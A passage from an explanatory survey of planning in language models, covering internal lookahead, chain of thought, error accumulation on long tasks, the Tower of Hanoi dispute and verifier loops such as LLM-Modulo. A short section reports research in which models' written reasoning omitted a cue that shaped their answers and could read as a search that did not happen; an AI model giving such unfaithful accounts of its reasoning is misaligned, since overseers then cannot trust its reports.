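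These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is far too large to be noise. Size alone can't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues also found strong steering at the line break in Gemma-3 27B, and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Something about the Gemma models may make this more likely. One possible reason is that they process a comma and a line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't rely on the line break.

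Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed. Their experiment is relevant to forward planning because it shows where Gemma-3 27B keeps the information that determines the rhyme, but it doesn't test whether the model chooses the words in between to lead to that rhyme.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their test to 60 short Python problems that Gemma-2-2B had solved. They could classify 24 of these, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One of the planning cases was a program that sorts pairs by their second element:

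```
sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

The "1" selects the second element, because Python counts from zero. When the model was about to write the comma after "marks", a feature was promoting the "1" eight tokens ahead. When the team suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and left out the sorting rule. This is a plausible case of backward planning, since the comma is needed only if more instructions follow.

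Another of their cases is less convincing. The task was to find the n-th tetrahedral number, and the solution used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The team traced the plan for the "2" in this formula to a feature on the word "find", near the start of the prompt. Language models can't attend to later positions, so the feature couldn't depend on the word "tetrahedral", which comes after "find", and can't have been a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but the test evidently doesn't rule out other reasons for the change.

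### Why training might produce planning

Training on the next token rewards a model for each prediction separately, so it isn't obvious why a network would prepare for later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compare two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something useless for the next token because it will help with a later one. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later too.

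In ordinary training, errors on later tokens can change the computation at earlier positions, which allows pre-caching. Wu and colleagues blocked these changes, a method they call myopic training. This method does not reward a network for preparing for later tokens, so how much worse the network does than an ordinary one measures pre-caching.

They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and at some positions it has to produce

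yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of the current number isn't needed for the current answer, but it is needed for the next ten. An ordinary two-layer network learned to compute it in advance. When every position required the sum, the ordinary network's error was 0.0074, while the myopic network's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

In language modelling, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

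Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give another explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one position may also run where it has no immediate use. They examined how a network trained on the board game Othello came to represent squares with no bearing on the next legal moves, and found that circuit sharing contributed more than pre-caching. A probe may therefore find information about later text at a position where the network does not yet need it and did not learn to prepare it.

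Backward planning doesn't require pre-caching. A representation of "accountant" helps the network predict the next token, "an", so ordinary training rewards it immediately. Choosing a rhyme before starting a line brings a much smaller immediate reward, because many opening words could lead to the same rhyme. This may be why Qwen-3 14B plans ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" but does little to prepare for its rhymes.

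Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they can no longer improve their predictions in simpler ways. They also point to teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed for the failures on star-shaped graphs. During training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" as its next input, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could encourage more planning, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

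Some evidence suggests that training models to follow instructions helps them plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models with this training. In Nainani's study, Gemma-2-2B without this training solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It already had features for later tokens, but these sometimes promoted the wrong token, so the training seems to have improved an existing ability.

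### How far ahead the plans reach

The plans in these experiments are short. Qwen-3 prepares for the next word or a brief phrase, Gemma-2-2B for a token eight places ahead, and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the end of a seven-word line. The solution to the three-block problem is much longer, and its six actions have to occur in a workable order. A representation of "rabbit" specifies the word that will end a line, but does not contain a sequence of steps for reaching it.

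The mechanisms also seem task-specific. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 uses different features and pathways to choose articles than to write couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Evidence that a model plans rhymes is therefore only weak evidence that it plans in other tasks.

Researchers have found longer plans in networks trained to play games. Nainani and colleagues cite a study of a chess program that represented good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. They also cite a study of a Sokoban-playing agent whose activations encoded a sequence of box moves. But each of these learned only one task, like the six-layer network that searched trees.

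A similar experiment with a language model could use the three blocks. Just before the model names the first block for the tower, researchers would look for a representation of "A goes on last", suppress it, and see whether the model picks up A instead of B.

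## What writing out the steps adds

Plans that researchers have found inside language models reach only a few words ahead, while a plan for a large Blocksworld task can run to hundreds of steps. Writing down intermediate results can partly make up for this limit, because the model can use them in every later forward pass.

### Text as working memory

A model that has to answer 6 × 7 + 9 × 4 immediately must find both products and add them in one forward pass. If it first writes "6 × 7 = 42, 9 × 4 = 36", it finds the products in earlier passes, and in a later pass it only has to read 42 and 36 and add them.

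The example model with 60 layers had a depth of 5,160 operations per pass, so a response of 1,000 tokens could in principle chain about five million operations. In practice the number is much lower, because many tokens only complete a word or a sentence.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of tokens a transformer writes before its answer. For an input of n tokens, and assuming some widely believed conjectures about complexity, the results are:

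| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most, but still not whether a route exists between two nodes of a directed graph |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a finite-state machine can solve, and some other problems |
| Polynomial in n (such as n² or n³) | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

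A plan is a route through a graph of situations, so the route problem matters for planning. A number of tokens proportional to n² is enough to solve the route problem.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the next pass adds up the recorded movements to find the machine's current position on the tape. Attention can then find what the machine last wrote there. With no limit on the length of the text, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

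These results don't show that real models plan well. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. It also uses an idealised form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

### Worked examples and trained reasoning

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. The user includes a few solved problems with their intermediate steps, or just adds "let's think step by step", and the model writes its own steps in the same style. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether such prompts teach a model a method. The paper was partly a response to early claims that language models could reason and plan without being trained to, such as those in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report on experiments with GPT-4.

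The test used 261 very easy Blocksworld problems. All the blocks started on the table, and the goal was a single tower, so the model only had to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The towers had 3 to 20 blocks, while the worked examples had 2 or 3.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
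| Worked example explaining why each action is allowed | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for building one tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

In the table, the method for any Blocksworld problem did nearly as well as the narrow one with two of the models, and better with Claude 3 Opus. The prompts that failed gave no method for Blocksworld. These results support a weaker claim than Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that chain of thought helps only when the examples closely match the problem, and that the models were matching patterns instead of learning a procedure.

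The evidence on problem size is stronger. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy also fell steeply on longer lists when it had to join the last letters of a list of words. On long lists, its answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number, so the model had learned the form of the answer better than the procedure.

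Sel and colleagues argue that worked examples suit planning badly because the examples lead straight from the problem to the answer, while a planner often has to try a move, notice that it fails and go back. A person writing examples could include failed attempts, but would have to guess which ones would help with a new problem.

Reasoning models don't depend on such examples, because reinforcement learning can teach them to check their work and abandon bad attempts. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-disputed paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with conventional counterparts on four puzzles of adjustable size. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

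Both models in each pair had the same number of tokens, so the conventional model could make several short attempts instead of one long one. It did at least as well as the reasoning model on easy puzzles. The reasoning model did clearly better on medium-difficulty puzzles, and both failed on the hardest. The medium-difficulty result suggests that the reasoning model's advantage came from how it used its tokens as well as from how many it had.

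Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every complete candidate solution from Claude's reasoning text and ran it in a simulator. On easy puzzles, a correct solution usually appeared early, but Claude then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, wrong candidates came first and the correct one appeared late, as expected from a search that rejects failed attempts. On the hardest puzzles, no correct candidate appeared, and Claude often settled on an early wrong answer.

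### Small errors in long plans

As in the Sokoban corridors, small errors add up over a long plan. If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it does so about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can complete half the time:

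H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model could complete ten times as many steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p stays the same, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption by giving the model a prompt with a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as a ready-made plan, so the model only had to execute it.

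Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but past errors made them worse too. A model trained to produce likely continuations of text may follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

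Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting conventional models to write a chain of thought didn't remove it, which suggests that the thinking models' training made the difference. But the software also deleted the thinking models' reasoning from earlier turns, and conventional models improved when the researchers removed their history. Part of the benefit may therefore come from starting each turn without the earlier reasoning.

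In another test, the models received all the words at once and had to return the total in one response. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, the longest lists that models could handle at least 80% of the time were:

| Model | Steps in one response |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

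If GPT-5 made errors independently and at a constant rate, its score would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These 2025 results show that a model can carry out a very long procedure in text without outside help, but not that it could have devised the procedure. A running total is also simpler to track than a table full of blocks.

Sinha's results also weaken an argument by Stechly and colleagues, who doubted that accumulated errors explained the failures they saw in arithmetic. They argued that there were no small errors to accumulate, because five models had correctly answered all 118 single-digit operations that the longer problems could contain. But a model that never fails on an isolated step may still fail on the same step far into a long text.

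Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a replacement for the constant error rate. They suggest that slight inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text and cause a wrong token once they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable constants: r, a noise rate per token, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

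where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, the curve is flat at first and then drops quickly. The last column shows a constant error rate chosen to match it at length 100.

| Length | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

They tested the formula on two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks. It fitted most of the results well and failed completely in one case. If the explanation is right, a model's accuracy can fall from near-perfect to near-zero as a task gets longer, even if the way it reasons stays the same.

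### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The argument over whether such drops show a failure of reasoning has centred on one of Apple's puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of n disks, the player first moves the other n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

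M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 1,023 with ten. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the method stays the same.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. The models started to write less reasoning near the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

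Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written mostly by Claude Opus. The decisive objection was that Apple had counted models as failing on puzzles that have no solution. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat for three people.

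Another objection was that the models had reached their 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, that is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen originally calculated a limit of about seven disks because he assumed that models would repeat the whole list of moves at every step. He corrected this and accepted that most models failed well before the real limit. He now argued that they chose to stop early, and quoted one model's output about cutting its answer short "to avoid making this too long".

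He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure. This shows that the models know the method, a standard programming exercise, but not that they can carry it out move by move.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and all the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 of 255 in the eight-disk puzzle. A model that breaks a rule at move 40 hasn't reached the output limit, so that limit can't be the main explanation. The model may still have reasoned too little because the answer looked long, which would fit the drop in reasoning tokens.

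*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It made about 40 more invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that every disk had reached the target peg.

Sinha and colleagues read Apple's results as failures of execution. In their view, the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, and giving them the algorithm made no difference because they already knew it. Lawsen similarly argued that choosing the next move in Tower of Hanoi takes almost no work, however many disks there are. On this reading, the puzzle barely tests whether a model can find a plan when good and bad choices are hard to tell apart.

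Even a constant error rate would produce a sudden drop in Tower of Hanoi success as disks are added, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 60% with nine, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. This weakens the argument of Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026) that a sharp decline is a sign of pattern matching, while true algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found drops that often exceeded 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, so newer models still have abrupt limits, whatever the cause.

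Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. This is hard to explain by accumulated errors alone, because a model applying one method with one error rate should get about equally far in both puzzles. The size of the puzzle evidently affected how Claude approached even the early moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Hanoi, the model still failed from about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. The river-crossing tests included only solvable cases, and Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

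The larger puzzles are easier because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, repeated until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, pairs have to split up, and the order of crossings matters. Gemini used the most reasoning tokens on these short, tightly constrained puzzles. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a task needs, as the long elevator plans in the study by Corrêa and colleagues also suggested.

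### Whether the written reasoning is the planning

Written steps such as "A is now covered, so start again" could be a poor guide to the computation that produced them, though a reader will naturally take them as a record of how the model planned. *State over Tokens* (2025) separates the tokens, which the model's later passes use in some way, from the text, which is what those tokens mean to someone reading English. A token may carry information the model needs that is not part of the token's ordinary meaning.

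Some experiments suggest that the meaning of the written steps matters less than it seems to. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models trained on reasoning traces irrelevant to their problems still learned to solve the tasks, so they can't have been following the traces as arguments about those problems. The extra tokens may have helped by giving the network more room for computation. Filler numbers did this for Astra on some benchmarks but not others, so more room is unlikely to explain all the benefits of a chain of thought.

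Stechly and colleagues found something similar with prompts. Worked examples with incorrect reasoning helped GPT-4 Turbo almost as much as correct ones. When asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, it scored 56% without worked steps, 99% with correct examples and 97% with incorrect ones. When asked to join the last letters of words, it scored 10%, 51% and 48%. But the examples may mainly have prompted the model to write out its steps, and the steps it then wrote may have been correct.

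A written explanation can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Stechly and colleagues cite research that gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" for a new question, but their chains of thought didn't mention the pattern. In planning, a model might likewise recognise a familiar puzzle, reuse the puzzle's usual solution and write a justification that reads as if the model had searched for it.

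In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating intermediate tokens as thoughts and to using their number as a measure of effort. They add that commercial models may show users only a summary of the tokens. A summary is even weaker evidence of how the model produced a plan, because the model didn't use the summary to produce it.

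Written steps can still be necessary. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without writing anything down, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. Something in R1's text very probably carried the running total from one pass to the next. By the same argument, when a model can produce a valid plan only after a long chain of thought, some of the planning must have depended on the tokens it wrote, even if their English meaning doesn't accurately describe that planning.

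## What re-prompting from outside adds

A model that writes out its steps can build on them, but everything in its response still comes from the prompt and its own computation. An outer loop can bring in more. Typically, a checker examines each plan and the program sends the result back to the model, until the checker accepts a plan or the program reaches a limit. The loop can improve the final plan in four ways:

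- More attempts: the model gets several chances, and one of them may succeed.
- Information: the checker reports something about the failed plan that helps the model change it.
- Search: the program keeps several partial plans, extends the promising ones and drops the rest.
- External state: the program records the current situation, so the model doesn't have to work it out from a long text.

Most systems combine several of these.

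### Five attempts and a verifier

Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved about 34% of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks from a prompt with one worked example. Suppose that every attempt at every task succeeds with probability 0.34, whatever happened in earlier attempts, and that a verifier recognises valid plans without error. Five attempts then fail only if each of them fails:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − 0.34)⁵ = 1 − 0.66⁵ ≈ 0.87

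The model is no better at planning than before, and most of the gain depends on the verifier. Without one, the program has five plans and no way to tell which are valid. If it picks one at random, the success rate is 34% again. Picking the most common answer works well for a sum, which has only one right answer, but valid plans for the same task can differ, so an invalid plan may appear more often than any valid one.

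The 87% is also optimistic, because some tasks are harder than others. An average of 34% could come from a model that solves half the tasks with probability 0.68 and never solves the other half. Five attempts would then solve about 50% of the tasks, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured these effects with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The other two domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld.

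| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Up to 15 rounds, verifier returns only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Up to 15 rounds, verifier returns the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
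| Up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Choosing the most common answer gained at most two points, while checking the same number of attempts with a verifier gained 5 to 28. In Blocksworld, 15 attempts per task solved 68% of the tasks. Independent attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so GPT-4 must have rarely or never solved the remaining tasks correctly.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Results in three of the four domains support this, but in Blocksworld, returning the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 fresh attempts achieved. With 100 tasks, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance. Returning all the errors did about as well, at 83%. Knowing where the error is probably helps because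 a Blocksworld plan with one illegal step may need only a small change.

However, fresh attempts use far fewer tokens. A loop with feedback resends the whole history of failed plans each time, so its prompts keep growing.

### Models that check their own plans

Many researchers hoped that a model could check its own answers, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a program can check a colouring by looking at each connection once, while finding a colouring may take a long search. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models, because if a model answers by approximate retrieval, the computational difficulty of the problem has little to do with how well it answers.

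GPT-4 was a poor verifier in these tests. It rejected about 96% of correct colourings and 97% of valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop kept discarding good answers and moving on to worse ones. Its explanations were often wrong too, citing connections that did not exist. Sometimes it correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it as wrong.

When GPT-4 checked Blocksworld plans, it rejected about 15% of valid ones and accepted about 19% of invalid ones. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, also found that it accepted many invalid Blocksworld plans. These error rates limit what repeated attempts can achieve. In the example with a 34% success rate, 100 attempts would produce 34 valid plans and 66 invalid ones, and GPT-4 would accept about 29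 of the valid plans and 12 of the invalid ones. Only about 70% of accepted plans would be valid, however many attempts the program allowed. With up to five attempts, the program would return a valid plan about 65% of the time, compared with 87% with a perfect verifier.

A later study got much better results from models of the same generation. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro propose a plan, criticise it and try again, up to ten times. A sound verifier scored the final plans but was not part of the loop. On PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model criticised each plan five times and took a majority vote. With a sound verifier in the loop, accuracy was 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while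 the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

Much of the difference comes from the critique prompt, which contained instructions to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of this prompt and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld tasks with three to seven blocks. Before any critique, about 56% of the plans were valid.

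| Critique prompt | Valid plans after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Rules of the domain, three-step procedure, instruction to verify each action | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% |

Nearly all the gain disappeared with the shortest prompt, which contained only an instruction to verify the plan "as chain-of-thought". The program also made far fewer calls with this prompt, because the model approved most plans early. A model that has to write out every intermediate state does much of what a verifier program does, and it can check the next action against the states it has written.

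These results contradict the general claim that language models cannot check plans, but they also show the limits of checking. On a version of Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini's score rose from 22.3% to 37.8% when it checked its own plans, and using a sound verifier instead did not raise the score further. Gemini seldom produced a good plan on this task, even though it could recognise one about as well as needed.

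The self-critique loop gives the model no outside information, so a reasoning model's ordinary output probably now includes some of what the loop added for 2024 models.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model generates a candidate plan and separate programs called critics check it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible, the schedule is consistent and the plan stays within budget. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, assess style or the user's preferences. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt. The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

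Any plan the framework returns is correct if the hard critics are sound, however bad the model's guesses are. But whether the framework finds a plan at all depends on the model, because the critics can only filter the plans the model produces.

In the group's experiments, with the verifier VAL as critic, performance reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds of re-prompting and 70% in Logistics. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because the model seldom wrote anything close to a valid plan.

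They also adapted the framework to *TravelPlanner*, with critics for constraints such as the budget and the variety of attractions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's best earlier score was 0.7%. Ten rounds of criticism multiplied the baseline performance by about six, but six times 0.7% is still only about 4%. Besides guessing itineraries, the language model converted them into a format that the critics could read, wrote code for several critics and, with light supervision, listed the critics that the task needed.

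Kambhampati and colleagues admit that a conventional planner is far more efficient when it can handle the problem. They argue for LLM-Modulo on problems that don't fit a planner's notation. They compare the approach to mission planning at NASA, where specialists examine a proposed plan and object if it breaks a constraint in their own area. Someone still has to supply each of LLM-Modulo's critics, and a plan can pass them all and fail for a reason none of them covers.

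### ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and AutoGPT

Several well-known systems also use an outer loop, but their papers are less explicit about what checks the plan. In ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, the model writes a short thought, chooses an action, reads the resulting observation, and then repeats. One of its tests was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues object that ReAct's prompts mostly dealt with one goal at a time, and that the simulated home tolerates mistakes. They also point out that the simulator acts as a verifier, because it rejects impossible actions, and that papers often don't acknowledge this.

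Results from AutoPlanBench, a set of small planning tasks, show that feedback from outside the model can help a good deal. Bohnet and colleagues reprint scores for a method called Act, in which a validator gave the model feedback after each step, and for chain of thought without such feedback. Act did better in six of nine domains, including 90% against 50% in Satellite and 50% against 10% in Rovers. Chain of thought did better in two, and both methods scored 100% in the other. With only about 20 tasks per domain, small differences mean little, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the validator's feedback from the effect of choosing one action at a time.

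Tree of Thoughts, the program that prompts a model to propose and evaluate partial solutions, adds a search over alternatives. Search can save a lot of work. A six-step plan with three options at each step has 3⁶ = 729 possible versions. A checker that examines only complete plans might have to reject hundreds of them, while one that could detect each wrong step immediately would need to examine at most 6 × 3 = 18 options.

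The saving depends on how well the checker judges partial plans. In the three-block problem, a program can easily reject an attempt to lift a covered block. But putting A on B too early is legal, so a checker would have to look ahead to see that the model will need to undo the move. Tree of Thoughts leaves this judgment to the language model.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the "tree" is mainly a way of producing varied prompts, which its designers wrote separately for each kind of problem, and that it has no deeper connection to search. Their evidence is that GPT-4's criticisms in Game of 24, one of the method's main tests, were often wrong. This objection goes too far, because a program that extends, scores and abandons partial solutions is searching even if its scores are unreliable. It is more convincing as a warning about the results, because most real planning problems lack a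 verifier like Game of 24's, which anyone can write in a few lines.

AutoGPT, an open-source program that drew wide attention in 2023, had no set sequence of steps. A user gave it a goal, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to choose the next task and carry it out with tools such as web search. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute enthusiasm for such agents to confusing "acting" with "planning". A model may be able to call a tool, but that doesn't guarantee that a series of calls will reach the goal. They didn't test AutoGPT, but their argument doesn't depend on how well it performed. When the model chooses the goals, acts on them and decides when it has finished, there is no independent check at any point.

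### When a person does the re-prompting

People who use chat systems often do the re-prompting themselves, pointing out problems until the plan looks right. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that this risks the Clever Hans effect, because the person may supply the answer without noticing, as the horse's trainer did.

Suppose the model writes the faulty four-action plan for the three blocks, and the user asks, "Are you sure you can pick up A at step three?" The user has already identified the step, the block and the kind of error for the model, and finding these may be the hardest part of the repair.

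Even just telling a model to try again can reveal the answer when there are few options. If it can only pick up A or B, rejecting A leaves B. Stechly and colleagues make the same point about multiple-choice tests, where a model that never repeats an answer needs at most n − 1 rejections to solve a question with n options, so they chose problems with many possible answers. The user also decides when to stop re-prompting, and one who stops at the first correct plan is acting as the verifier.

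A good plan at the end of a conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do alone. A fairer test would fix the wording of the feedback and the number of attempts in advance, then compare the result with that of the same number of fresh attempts. LLM-Modulo limits the user's influence by keeping people out of the repeated prompting. An expert helps build the critics once for each domain, and a user clarifies each problem once at the start.

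### Current models with and without the loop

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. A newer system by La Malfa and colleagues gives a language model an outer loop and a conventional planner. The model turns the English description into PDDL files, and a planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan. If something goes wrong, the model reads the error messages and chooses a specialised prompt to repair the files, such as one for syntax errors or one for missing constraints. It can do this up to four times.

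On four sets of PlanBench tasks, the results for two recent models could hardly have been more different:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Renamed Logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

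GPT-5.4 appears to depend on the loop and Gemini 3 Flash doesn't, but GPT-5.4's baseline is suspiciously low. Alone, it averaged about 28% on these tasks, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same company, averaged 76.6%. GPT-5 also did far better on the much larger tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues don't state how much reasoning they allowed either model. GPT-5.4 may have answered with little or no chain of thought, in which case the table compares a planner with a model that could barely reason before answering, if at all.

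The scoring may also have lowered the baseline, because the judge, GPT-5-mini, could have marked a valid plan as wrong if it differed from the reference. This can't explain most of the gap, since the same judge accepted Gemini's plans.

The gains also don't show that feedback made GPT-5.4 a better planner, since in this system Fast Downward or another planner finds the sequence of actions. A score of 100% shows that GPT-5.4 could describe the task correctly after at most a few repairs. Kambhampati and colleagues call models in this role "glorified translators". The role is still useful, because writing PDDL files takes expertise that most users don't have.

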